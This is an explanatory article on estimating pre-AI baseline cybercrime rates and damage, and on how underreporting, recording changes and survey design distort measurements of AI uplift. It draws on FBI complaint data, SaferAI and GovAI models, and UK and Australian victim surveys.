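# Estimating baseline cyber incident rates under underreporting when measuring AI uplift

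## What is a pre-AI baseline, and which incidents are missing from it?

A cyber attack is a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from a computer system, or to use one to defraud someone. Attackers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work, and AI companies and governments want to know how much harm that adds. To measure it, they need a pre-AI baseline, which is the rate of incidents, or the damage from them, that would occur if attackers made no significant use of AI. AI uplift is the increase over this baseline caused by attackers' use of AI.

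The baseline matters because the same percentage uplift adds more damage when the baseline is larger. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, calculates the added damage by multiplying the baseline by the percentage uplift. It estimates current damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An uplift of 20% would add $100 billion, enough to cross the damage thresholds at which some AI companies say they would add safeguards. The report concludes that the data are too incomplete to show incremental increases directly.

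An incident is a successful cyber attack, though some sources also count attempts. An incident rate is the number of incidents in a given population over a given period, such as ransomware incidents per 1,000 hospitals per year (ransomware is software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). Without a population and a period, a rising count is hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts mix together how readily people report, how many are exposed, and how often exposure leads to harm.

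"Uplift" can mean a change in the number of incidents or, as is usual in AI testing, a change in what a person can do when given AI (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026). The second need not lead to the first. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models yearly damage as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Suppose 100 groups make 20 attempts each in a year and 5% succeed, which gives 100 incidents. If AI raises the success rate to 6%, there are 120 incidents, an uplift of 20%. If AI only halves the time an attempt takes, and the groups were already short of people to negotiate ransoms, they may still make 20 attempts each, in which case the uplift in incidents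 is zero.

For the same reason, an AI-assisted attack, in which the attacker used AI for at least one step, differs from an AI-caused incident, which would not have happened, or not succeeded, without AI. Suppose a gang that has emailed fake invoices for years starts using a chatbot to write them. Its attacks are now AI-assisted, but if the emails fool the same accounts departments as before, AI has caused none of its incidents. If every gang switched in this way with the same results, all attacks would be AI-assisted but there would be no uplift. Even a count of AI-caused incidents can overstate the uplift, because a gang that uses AI to get into a bank may leave alone a smaller firm it would otherwise have robbed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence of attackers' AI use comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely allow anyone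 to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

### Historical and counterfactual baselines

A pre-AI baseline can be historical or counterfactual. A historical baseline is the rate of incidents in some period before attackers used AI. A counterfactual baseline is what today's rate would be if attackers had not used AI. AI uplift is defined relative to the counterfactual rate, which nobody can observe, so researchers tend to use the historical rate instead.

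Murray and colleagues explicitly define their baseline as a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest task in the hacking benchmarks they use. They estimate its incident rates from statistics that mostly cover the two or three years before they wrote, arguing that few attackers had adopted AI by then. They support this with low benchmark scores. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems. But a model that solves one task in eight can solve the easiest ones, so GPT-4o was already too capable to fit their definition. Hacking scores are also a poor guide to how well a model writes phishing emails, which chatbots could do well long before they could break into anything. The argument also weakens over time, because a baseline drawn at the end of 2026 from the previous two or three years would include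 a period when AI developers were already reporting attackers among their users.

Going further back brings in a different error, because the rate was moving anyway. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the number of complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the main US channel for reporting online crime:

| Year | Complaints | Increase from that year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
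| 2015 | 288,012 | 250% |
| 2020 | 791,790 | 27% |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | – |

About 70% of the ten-year rise came before 2021, and so before the release of ChatGPT. ASIS's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*, an article from the security managers' association, describes a sharp jump during the COVID-19 pandemic. An analyst who took 2015 as the pre-AI year and credited the difference to AI would be crediting it with the pandemic. (These are complaints, of course, and part of the rise may be people learning where to complain.)

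A historical baseline may be too high or too low for the present, and you can't tell which from its age alone. Defences, targets and criminal markets change from year to year, and some changes raise the incident rate while others lower it. Companies block attacks that used to work by requiring a second login step, but they also make new attacks possible by moving their records online. Criminal groups split, rebrand and get arrested, and the FBI identified 63 new ransomware variants through complaints in 2025.

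Defenders also use AI, so the historical and counterfactual baselines can give different estimates of uplift. Suppose there were 100 incidents a year before AI, and defenders' AI alone would have cut that to 80, but attackers' AI has brought it back to 100. The uplift is zero against the historical baseline, but 20 incidents on top of 80, or 25%, against the counterfactual baseline, in which only attackers lack AI. Measuring the net effect of AI on both sides requires a third comparison, with a world in which neither side has it.

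Each new AI model can also be compared with the models already on the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts this comparison for judging what one release adds but warns against relying on it alone, because the reference point rises with every release. If five successive models each raised the incident rate by 10% over the previous one, each comparison would show only a 10% increase, but the rate would have risen by 61% in total.

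### From attack to statistic

Incident databases understate the past rate of cyber incidents because most incidents never enter them. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) uses three steps from the economist Sasha Romanosky to describe how an incident reaches a database. Someone must detect it, someone must report it, and someone must record it. Measuring AI uplift adds a fourth step, because someone must also label the incident as AI-assisted.

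Take 1,000 intrusions. Victims notice 60% of them, which leaves 600. They report 30% of those, or 180, and the agency that receives the reports enters 90% of them in its data:

1,000 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 162

The recorded share is the fraction of real incidents that ends up in a given dataset, here 16.2%. An analyst who knew this share could divide the 162 records by 0.162 to recover the total of 1,000. The reporting rate is the factor people quote most, usually at less than the 30% used here. Lukosiute and colleagues collect estimates of 10% to 18% for businesses and about 14% from Britain's National Crime Agency. With a reporting rate of 14% instead of 30%, the same 1,000 intrusions would leave only 76 records.

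Incidents go uncounted for different reasons at each step. Victims often fail to notice an incident because nothing visibly breaks. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), a study by a US expert panel, gives the example of people who do not know that their details were in a data breach until someone notifies them. Victims who do notice may see no point in going to the police if their bank has refunded them, and companies may not report for fear of harming their reputation. Some victims try to report, but the police send them to a support organisation that suggests telling the police. At the recording step, an agency may discard a report because it falls below a legal threshold, or never receive it because the victim told a different office.

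The label for AI use is the least reliable part of the data. Suppose attackers used AI in 200 of the 1,000 intrusions, and these reach the data at the same rate as the rest, so about 32 are on record. If investigators recognise AI in one case out of four, the dataset shows only 8. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, and 16 of them mentioned AI. Ransomware groups may have used little AI, or victims may have had little way of knowing about it. There is also no earlier series for comparison. In its three-year comparison for complainants over 60, the FBI marks the AI category as not captured in 2023 and 2024.

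Some kinds of incident go unrecorded more often than others, so the data also misrepresent the mix of incidents. Suppose the 1,000 intrusions consist of 500 ransomware attacks, which victims always notice, and 500 silent data thefts, of which they notice 20%. Victims still notice 60% overall, and with the other rates unchanged there are still 162 records. But 135 of these are ransomware and 27 are thefts, so ransomware makes up 83% of the records when it is only half of the intrusions.

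*On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) used freedom-of-information requests to obtain data on incidents that operators of essential services must report by law. All five cyber attacks that crossed the reporting threshold in English healthcare in 2024 were ransomware. By contrast, 36% of the attacks that the US cybersecurity agency CISA chose to publicise concerned espionage. Five cases are few, and CISA's selection is not a random sample. Still, British operators must report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of a service, and espionage that only copies files has no such effect.

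### The dark figure

Crime statistics have the same problem. The encyclopedia article *Statistics* reports that by the end of the nineteenth century critics already called court and prison figures incomplete because of a "dark figure" of undetected, unreported or unrecorded crime. The classic treatment, *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967), defines the term as occurrences that count as crime by some criterion but do not appear in the statistics of the agency whose data one is using. In the example above, the dark figure is 838.

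Biderman and Reiss contrasted "realists", who wanted data that captured as much as possible of the crime that really takes place, with "institutionalists", who held that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organised response to it. They concluded that the main question about any new source is which crimes it selects, rather than how many it reveals. They applied this even to victimisation surveys, which ask people about crimes whether or not the police know of them. Similarly, a new source may add thousands of incidents to the baseline for AI uplift and still distort it if those incidents are mostly of one kind.

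### Which crimes count

The institution that keeps the count also decides what belongs in it. The National Academies define cybercrime as crime in which computers, data and networks are central to the offence, and sort it into six categories:

| Category | Acts | Role of the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Against machines, data or systems, such as ransomware and unlawful access | Cyber-dependent: impossible without it |
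| 2 | Fraud, identity theft and other acts against property | Cyber-enabled: makes an older crime easier |
| 3–5 | Against individuals (non-sexual, sexual) and against groups | Cyber-enabled |
| 6 | Any crime with incidental use of technology | Incidental |

The term "cyber-assisted" can mislead because sources use it differently. Lukosiute and colleagues apply it to online fraud, while an older scheme that the National Academies cite reserves it for crimes in which the computer is incidental.

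The count depends heavily on which categories are included. Of the million complaints to the FBI in 2025, 452,868 were about cyber-enabled fraud. The five types that the FBI groups as cyber threats (ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets and SIM swaps, in which a thief takes over a phone number) come to 10,153, or 1% of the total. The FBI lists 67,456 "personal data breaches" separately, and adding them would raise that share to nearly 8%. The apparent role of AI also varies by category. Complainants mentioned AI in 6% of investment scams but in 1.4% of the cyber threats, so a study of "AI-enabled cybercrime" can be almost entirely about fraud.

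A baseline also depends on what counts as one incident. The National Academies ask whether a ransomware attack on a hospital should be counted by the machine where the attackers got in, by all the machines they locked, or by the patients who went without treatment. Also, not every security failure is a crime. Of the reports that Ali and Hicks obtained, 29% concerned cybersecurity, and one of the others was about a power cut.

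### Who keeps the records

No single body counts all incidents, so a baseline estimate starts from one or more partial records. Police and complaint data include only incidents that victims choose to report, and sometimes not all of those. The FBI's ransomware count, for example, omits victims who reported directly to one of its field offices. Regulators' breach notices cover incidents that organisations must disclose by law. Ali and Hicks found 30 cyber incidents reported under the British rules for essential services in 2024, while the country's National Cyber Security Centre, which has a wider remit, counted 89 significant incidents in the year to August 2024.

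Leak sites are websites where ransomware groups name victims, usually those who have not paid, so victims who pay quickly tend to be absent. Incident response firms, which victims hire to investigate and repair the damage, know their cases in detail but see only paying clients. Insurers see only the losses that policyholders claim, so they miss uninsured victims and losses too small to be worth claiming. Security vendors see what their software detects on customers' machines, and much of that consists of blocked attempts.

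## How does a wrong baseline distort an estimate of AI uplift?

To estimate uplift from records, an analyst compares two counts that both leave incidents out. Let N₀ be the true number of incidents in a baseline year and N₁ the true number in a later year, and let r₀ and r₁ be the recorded shares in those years. The dataset then holds C₀ = r₀N₀ incidents for the baseline year and C₁ = r₁N₁ for the later one, and dividing gives

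C₁ / C₀ = (N₁ / N₀) × (r₁ / r₀)

The observed ratio is the true ratio times the ratio of the recorded shares. If the recorded share stays constant, it cancels, and the observed ratio is correct however few incidents reach the dataset. If the share changes, the observed ratio is wrong by the same factor.

| True incidents | Recorded share | Records | Apparent change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
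| 10,000 → 10,000 | 15% → 18% | 1,500 → 1,800 | +20% | 0 |
| 10,000 → 12,000 | 15% → 15% | 1,500 → 1,800 | +20% | +20% |
| 10,000 → 12,000 | 15% → 18% | 1,500 → 2,160 | +44% | +20% |
| 10,000 → 12,000 | 15% → 12.5% | 1,500 → 1,500 | 0 | +20% |

Recorded incidents can rise from 1,500 to 1,800 because attacks increased by 20%, or because a new law made more victims report while attacks stayed flat. An analyst cannot tell which happened from the two totals alone.

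Even a constant share distorts the absolute difference. With the share fixed at 15%, 2,000 additional incidents produce only 300 additional records. To get back to 2,000 the analyst has to know the share itself. One who believed it was 10% would estimate 15,000 and 18,000 incidents, which is still a 20% rise but 3,000 extra incidents instead of 2,000. If the share changes as well, the difference has two parts:

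C₁ − C₀ = r₀(N₁ − N₀) + (r₁ − r₀)N₁

For the row with a 44% apparent rise, this is 300 records from additional attacks plus 360 from better recording.

The relative change in the share of incidents recorded determines how much it distorts a trend. A change of three percentage points is a fifth of a 15% share but a twentieth of a 60% share, so trends are least reliable for the crimes that victims report least. Suppose an analyst sees a 20% rise in recorded incidents and knows only that the recorded share changed by no more than 10% of its earlier value in either direction. The true rise is then between 9% (1.2 / 1.1) and 33% (1.2 / 0.9).

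The true ratio also reflects changes unrelated to AI. If u is the AI uplift, g is the growth that would have occurred without it, and r₁ / r₀ is the change in the recorded share, the observed ratio is (1 + u)(1 + g)(r₁ / r₀). With an uplift of 20%, better defences that would have cut incidents by 10%, and a recorded share that grew by a tenth, the counts rise by 19%, which is close to the true uplift only because the other two changes happen to nearly cancel.

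### How SaferAI builds a baseline

Some researchers build the baseline from its parts instead of comparing yearly totals. Murray, of the research organisation SaferAI, and colleagues did this in December 2025 for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimated each of the four factors described above using figures from the cybersecurity press, government agencies, police, and companies that sell security products or advice.

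They treat these data as unaffected by AI because most cover years when few attackers used it. But some of the data are from 2025, including a survey of victims' costs and a count of victims claimed by one ransomware group. If AI had already raised the damage in such data by 10% over a world without AI, and has now raised it by 32% over that same world, comparing the two would give an uplift of only 20%.

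Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had one cybersecurity expert review each model, and they usually accepted the changes the expert proposed. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, they describe testing this review by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, so at least one reviewer was reading carefully. But reviewers know the same published cases as everyone else, so they may still accept a wrong number that fits those cases. The team also acknowledges that showing experts a finished model may pull their judgement towards it.

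### The small-business ransomware model

The team published one baseline model in full. It covers gangs of about ten people, called affiliates, who rent ransomware from a larger criminal group. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through known flaws in internet-facing software, then steal and encrypt the data.

No source gives the number of such gangs, so the team starts from LockBit, a ransomware group that had 193 affiliates at its height. It assumes 150 affiliates for each of the three largest groups and 50 for each of five others, for a total of 700. It then estimates that about a third of these (rounded to 200) are ten-person gangs, 40% of those attack firms this size, 40% of those use both theft and encryption, and 29% of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

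The team had three estimates of the number of attempts a gang makes per year. Staff time would allow about 150, known victims per affiliate suggested 350, and the income a gang would need to stay motivated suggested 400. The team chose 200, giving most weight to staff time.

The chance of success is the product of nine steps, such as getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and encrypting the files (80%). Multiplied together, they give 6.4%. The damage per success is $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't, plus $650,000 in recovery costs, or about $0.8 million. The total is

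10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Missing records and publicity affect these factors differently:

| Factor | Value | Main evidence | Likely error from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | Affiliates of known groups | Too low |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | Staff time, known victims | Too low |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Expert judgement, published cases | Too high |
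| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Victims' most significant attacks | Too high |

Underreporting makes estimates of activity too low. The team estimates that there are around 80 ransomware groups but counts the affiliates of only eight. Its victim figures come partly from gangs' own claims, and leak sites usually omit victims who pay. If 30% of victims pay, the rate used in the model, and none of them appear on the sites, the true number of victims is 1.43 times the number listed.

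Published cases overstate the chance of success, because attackers mostly reveal the attacks that worked and a company has little reason to announce one that failed. The cost figures also overstate the average damage, because they come from surveys by the security company Sophos that asked each company about its *most significant* ransomware attack. A company that suffered three attacks costing $50,000, $100,000 and $650,000 would report $650,000, while the average was $267,000.

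Errors in the number of attempts and the success rate can cancel. The estimate of 350 attempts comes from dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of 10%. If 10% is too high, 350 is too low, but multiplying the two still gives the right number of successes. The errors no longer necessarily cancel once the team uses a success rate of 6.4% and estimates attempts mainly from staff time.

A larger problem in the same calculation is that it defines "affiliate" inconsistently. LockBit had more than 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. To estimate attempts, the team treats this as a figure per person and multiplies it by ten to get a figure per gang. But when it counted gangs, it treated an affiliate as a group. If an affiliate is a group, the historical estimate would be 35 attempts per gang instead of 350. Two LockBit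 affiliates prosecuted in the US had each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, which supports treating the figure as per person, though prosecutors may well have caught unusually busy affiliates.

How much these errors cancel out depends on their sizes, which nobody knows. The three alternatives to SaferAI's values in the table below are invented, but all have more gangs, more attempts, a lower chance of success and less damage per success.

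| | Gangs | Attempts | Success | Damage per success | Total a year | Added by a 20% uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's values | 10 | 200 | 6.4% | $0.8m | $102m | $20m |
| Errors cancel | 20 | 300 | 4% | $0.4m | $96m | $19m |
| Missing activity dominates | 30 | 400 | 6% | $0.6m | $432m | $86m |
| Publicity dominates | 12 | 220 | 3% | $0.3m | $24m | $5m |

The team checked its result against outside data. The gangs in its model would collect about $21 million a year in ransoms, which comes to about $600 million when scaled up to the team's estimate of the total number of affiliates. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency analysis firm, traced $813 million in ransom payments in 2024. The two totals are reasonably close, but ransoms are only a fifth of the damage in the model, and the check doesn't cover the recovery costs that make up the rest.

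A baseline error that multiplies the damage by the same factor with and without AI changes the dollar figures but cancels in the ratio. In these models the error may not cancel, because experts saw the baseline value for each factor before estimating it again for attackers with AI. For most scenarios the "experts" were copies of an AI model playing different specialists, and they often gave a high baseline as the reason AI could add little. If gangs already succeed at a step 80% of the time, AI can raise that rate by at most a quarter, but if the true rate is 50%, AI could double it. A baseline that is too high can therefore make the estimated uplift too low.

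In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' estimates made AI appear to *reduce* the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But the experts also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average. Part of the apparent reduction therefore came from a change in how the estimates were made, just as a shift in the share of incidents recorded produces a false change in the incident rate.

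### GovAI's damage estimate

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate total global cybercrime damage rather than the damage from individual scenarios. Their estimate of $500 billion a year consists of about $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses and public bodies, and $100 billion spent on prevention.

The business figure starts from a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered harm such as stolen money or lost files. The worst incident cost the harmed firms £8,260 on average, which averages $726 across all the surveyed firms. The researchers triple this to allow for each firm's other incidents, then multiply by 1.4 million firms, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from Britain to the world. The result is about $176 billion, which they report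 as $200 billion.

They say openly that the tripling is a guess. If each affected firm's worst incident were its only cost, the total would be about $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks a year that such a firm reports cost as much as its worst one, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. They expect the true figure to be closer to the lower one, because a few bad incidents usually account for most of the damage.

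For individuals, the report uses a 2020 survey of some 10,000 American adults, which implies an average loss of $49 per person per year from six types of crime. To include other types, it divides by the share of cybercrime that those six make up, but it is inconsistent about this share. Its table lists 14%, while the calculation next to it uses 30%. With 30% the result is $207 billion (the table has $240 billion), and with 14% it is $444 billion, which would bring the overall total to about $740 billion. Both percentages come from FBI complaints, so underreporting affects the estimate even though the survey was meant to avoid it. If victims report the six types more readily than other crimes, the true share is lower and the damage is higher.

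The prevention figure is half of companies' estimated cybersecurity spending, and that share is also an assumption. Including prevention spending complicates the uplift calculation, because a 20% rise adds $100 billion only if prevention spending also rises by 20%. If attacks do 20% more damage but companies spend no more on prevention, the increase is 20% of $400 billion, or $80 billion.

*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* also gives two ranges for its total. The summary and final estimate give a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, as does GovAI's web page for the report. But the outline gives $200 billion to $550 billion, without a probability or a supporting calculation. The wider interval is the one to use, because the choice between 14% and 30% alone is enough to move the total outside the narrower one.

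### Extrapolating from FBI complaints

Many people cite FBI complaint data as a measure of cybercrime worldwide, so Lukosiute and colleagues work out what those data would imply. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI for 2024. If they reported one crime in ten, and if losses are proportional to the size of an economy, then

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 = about $630 billion

where 3.8 is the world's economic output divided by that of the United States. If victims reported 90% of crimes instead, the same calculation would give about $70 billion. The researchers call that rate extreme, but it shows that the reporting rate alone can move the answer by a factor of nine. Even within the 10% to 18% that they quote for businesses, the result runs from $631 billion down to $350 billion.

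The figure of one in ten comes from a former head of the FBI's complaint centre, who said that complaints in 2016 represented 10% to 12% of victims, though the basis for that is unclear. The calculation also assumes that unreported crimes cost as much on average as reported ones, when people who lose more are probably more likely to report. Suppose victims report one crime in ten and an unreported crime costs a quarter as much as a reported one. There would then be $2.25 of unreported losses for every dollar in the FBI's figures, and the world total would fall from $630 billion to $205 billion. The FBI's figures would include 10% of the crimes but 31% of the losses. An analyst correcting damage estimates needs the share of losses that is reported, but most published reporting rates give the share of crimes.

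The extrapolation doesn't help measure change. If an analyst multiplies each year's complaints by 10 and then by 3.8, the estimated world total rises by the same percentage as the complaints do. Any change in how readily victims complain therefore changes the estimate, even if the number of incidents stays the same.

### Why the totals cannot show AI's effect

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that total damage is too uncertain for anyone to detect gradual increases caused by AI. They point out that definitions of cybercrime keep changing and that sources measure it inconsistently, so the error varies from year to year. These reasons are stronger than the width of their interval, which does not prove the conclusion by itself. If the error were the same every year, it would cancel, and researchers could measure a 20% rise without knowing whether the total is $100 billion or $1 trillion.

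A small change in the share of attacks that are recorded can be mistaken for a change in the number of attacks. If the share rises from 14% to 16.8%, recorded attacks increase by 20% even if the actual number stays the same. A rise to 14.28% produces a 2% increase. No existing source establishes the share to within a fraction of a percentage point. As an alternative, the researchers propose a standing panel of experts. The panel would track signs of AI use, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in whom fraud gangs hire, across a representative set of crimes and judge from them whether uplift has passed a given level.

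A very large effect would be easier to detect. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly estimates of harm show no rise, its makers should review it. This test is sound even with poor data, because the share of harm that gets recorded would have to fall by 90% to hide a tenfold rise. But it would not catch a model that wrongly predicted a 20% rise.

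### When the absolute number matters

Some AI developers set a dollar threshold for severe damage in their safety frameworks. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, OpenAI puts it at "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Anthropic's original policy referred to a similar level, but later versions give no explicit figure. xAI and SB 53, a California law on large AI developers, both use $1 billion.

If B is the baseline damage and T the threshold, AI has to raise damage by T / B to reach it:

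| Baseline damage a year | To add $1 billion | To add $10 billion | To add $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $500 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

GovAI's 90% interval for baseline damage includes both $100 billion and $1 trillion, so AI could add $100 billion by doubling the damage or by raising it by a tenth. A developer that knew the uplift was 20% would still not know whether AI had added $20 billion or $200 billion. Using raw records as the baseline would be worse. Twenty percent of the losses reported to the FBI is $3.3 billion, while 20% of the extrapolated world total is $126 billion. Both figures would pass a $1 billion threshold, but only the second would pass a $100 billion one.

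Whether yearly totals belong in this comparison is also debatable. Most frameworks focus on a single catastrophic event, whereas cybercrime causes damage through many small ones. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for them to assess the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which could cover a rise in many smaller attacks.

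Other questions need only a ratio. An analyst can use incomplete counts to find out whether attacks are growing faster than before, or faster against hospitals than against banks, as long as the share of attacks recorded in each group stays constant over time. The share can differ between hospitals and banks because it cancels out when each group's later count is divided by its earlier one.

Deciding where to spend money usually requires absolute numbers. Suppose AI raises ransomware damage by 50% from a baseline of $10 billion, and fraud by 5% from a baseline of $200 billion. AI has then added $5 billion of ransomware damage and $10 billion of fraud, although the percentages alone would make ransomware look like the more urgent problem.

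## How much do victim surveys show to be unreported, and what do they miss?

Victimisation surveys also reach victims who told nobody, so they provide both a prevalence and a reporting rate, which police records cannot. The prevalence is the share of respondents who were victims in a given period, usually the past 12 months. The reporting rate is the share of those victims who told the police or another body. If 1,000 firms take part, 50 had a ransomware attack in the past year, and 8 of those 50 told the police, the prevalence is 5% and the reporting rate is 16%.

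The reporting rate covers only one of the steps between an attack and a statistic. In the earlier example of 1,000 intrusions, a survey could show that victims report 30% of the intrusions they notice. An analyst who also knew that the agency records 90% of reports could divide the 162 records by 0.30 × 0.90 to recover the 600 intrusions that victims noticed, but this estimate would still omit the 400 they didn't notice.

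Prevalence counts victims, so a firm with 20 attacks counts once. Surveys also tend to ask each victim whether they reported one particular attack, and the measured reporting rate depends on which attack that is. Suppose 100 firms have 10 attacks each, and each firm reports only its worst. A survey that asks about the worst attack will find a reporting rate of 100%, although the firms reported only 10% of their attacks.

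### The UK and Australian surveys

The UK government surveys businesses about cyber attacks every year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses, nearly all interviewed by phone, between August and December 2025. Forty-three percent had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same share as a year earlier.

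That figure includes failed attempts, and one fraudulent email to a member of staff is enough to count. About half of the affected businesses had experienced phishing and nothing else. The share falls quickly as the definition gets stricter:

| What the business experienced | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, including attempts | 43% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% |
| A breach or attack with a harmful outcome, such as lost money or files | 8% |
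| A cyber crime other than phishing | 3% |
| A ransomware attack, including attempts | 1% |
| A ransomware attack with a ransom demand | 0.6% |

The survey counts phishing as a crime only if someone at the firm responded to the message or the attackers targeted that firm specifically.

The share of businesses with a ransomware attack fell from 3% to 1% in a year, while the share with a ransomware *crime*, which requires a ransom demand, was reported as 1% in both years. Much of this difference comes from rounding. About a fifth of all businesses were crime victims in both surveys, and ransomware affected 7% of those victims in the earlier survey and 3% in the later one. Ransomware crime therefore fell from about 1.4% to 0.6% of all businesses, and both figures round to 1%.

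Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Cybercrime in Australia 2025*, surveyed 10,593 adult internet users. In the year before the survey, 45.5% had been victims of online abuse, malware, identity crime or fraud. Adjusting for differences between the two years' samples gives 45.1%, down from 47.8% in 2024. The British figure of 43% is similar only by coincidence, since it mostly counts phishing emails to firms, while the Australian figure includes harassment of individuals.

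The Australian survey also differs in drawing its respondents from online panels, whose members answer questions for rewards. The researchers matched the sample to the population by age, gender and place of residence, but they warn that the results cannot be generalised beyond the respondents. They asked about symptoms instead of crimes, because many people don't know what malware is. Respondents said whether, for example, programs had opened on their own or files had gone missing, and whether they thought an ageing device was to blame. This method counts victims who don't know the terms for what happened to them, but probably also some people whose devices were just faulty.

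### How often victims report

The Australian survey gives reporting rates for each type of crime. An official report here means one that the police or ReportCyber, the national online reporting system, acknowledged. Victims answered about their most recent incident.

| Crime type | Victims in the past year | Sought help from police or ReportCyber | Made an official report | Made an official report, among those who lost money |
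|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online abuse and harassment | 24.9% | 18.9% | 11.7% | 31.9% |
| Malware | 21.5% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 28.6% |
| Identity crime | 20.6% | 19.0% | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| Fraud and scams | 11.4% | 22.1% | 13.7% | 23.3% |

Voce and Morgan compare these rates with those for offline crimes. Australians report 84% of motor vehicle thefts to the police, 75% of house break-ins, 48% of attempted break-ins and 37% of other thefts. One explanation for the gap is that burglary victims lose something and need a police report to claim on their insurance, while most cybercrime victims lose no money. This explains only part of the gap, because cybercrime victims who lost money reported more often than those who didn't, but still less often than victims of ordinary theft.

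The last column also supports the earlier assumption that victims with larger losses report more often. Only about one malware victim in ten lost money, so the overall reporting rate of 7.0% implies that about 5% of those who lost nothing reported, a sixth of the rate among those who lost money.

Reporting rates also change from year to year. Among identity crime victims, the rate rose from 10.3% to 13.0% between 2024 and 2025, while the adjusted prevalence fell from 22.1% to 20.4%. Multiplying the two changes gives

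(20.4 / 22.1) × (13.0 / 10.3) = 1.17

so official reports would have risen by about 17% while the number of victims fell by 8%. An analyst with only the official reports would have got the direction of the trend wrong. For malware the reporting rate moved the other way, from 9.5% to 7.0%, which would hide a rise in attacks of up to a third.

The British survey gives a much higher reporting rate because it counts reports to anyone outside the business. Of the affected businesses, 40% reported their most disruptive attack externally, but many of these told only the company that looks after their IT. Of the 970 businesses that could describe a most disruptive attack, 204 told someone other than their IT provider, and 9% of those 204 told Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre for fraud and cybercrime. That is roughly 2% of affected businesses, ignoring the survey's weights. An analyst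 who applied the 40% rate to Action Fraud's records would multiply them by 2.5, when the appropriate factor is around 50.

A reporting rate is useful for correcting a dataset only if it measures the share of victims who end up in that dataset. Matthijsse, van't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2025), in *To report or not to report*, surveyed Dutch freelancers and firms with up to 250 employees, and found 189 that had at some time been victims of ransomware. Of these, 17.5% had contacted the police, but only eight (4.2%) had made an official report. If the police hold 100 official reports, the contact rate implies 571 incidents, while the official-report rate implies about 2,400.

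### Who stays silent, and why

Among British businesses that did not report their most disruptive attack, the most common reason was that they thought it too insignificant (72%). This is plausible, because the attack was usually a phishing email and the median cost was £0. Another 10% did not know whom to tell, and 5% thought reporting would make no difference.

Australian victims gave similar reasons, but these varied by crime. Among those who made no official report, 62% of malware victims and 40% of fraud victims gave reasons related to the seriousness of the incident, such as being able to deal with it themselves. Of the fraud victims, 52% did not know how to report or doubted that it would help, and 16% felt ashamed, compared with 5% of malware victims.

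Victims' reasons for not reporting affect how much the missing reports matter. If victims don't report because the incident was minor, many incidents are missing from official figures but little damage is. When victims don't report out of shame, the missing losses can be large. Publicity can quickly reduce the number who don't report because they don't know where to. About 22% of the identity crime victims who made no official report did not know that they could go to the police or ReportCyber. If a campaign persuaded a quarter of them to report, the reporting rate would rise from 13% to nearly 18%, and official reports would increase by more than a third with no increase in crime.

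Some groups are much less likely to report than others. Australians aged 65 and over officially reported 6.7% of identity crimes, compared with 18.9% for those aged 25 to 34. If criminals used AI to target more older people and fewer young adults, official reports could fall while the number of victims stayed the same.

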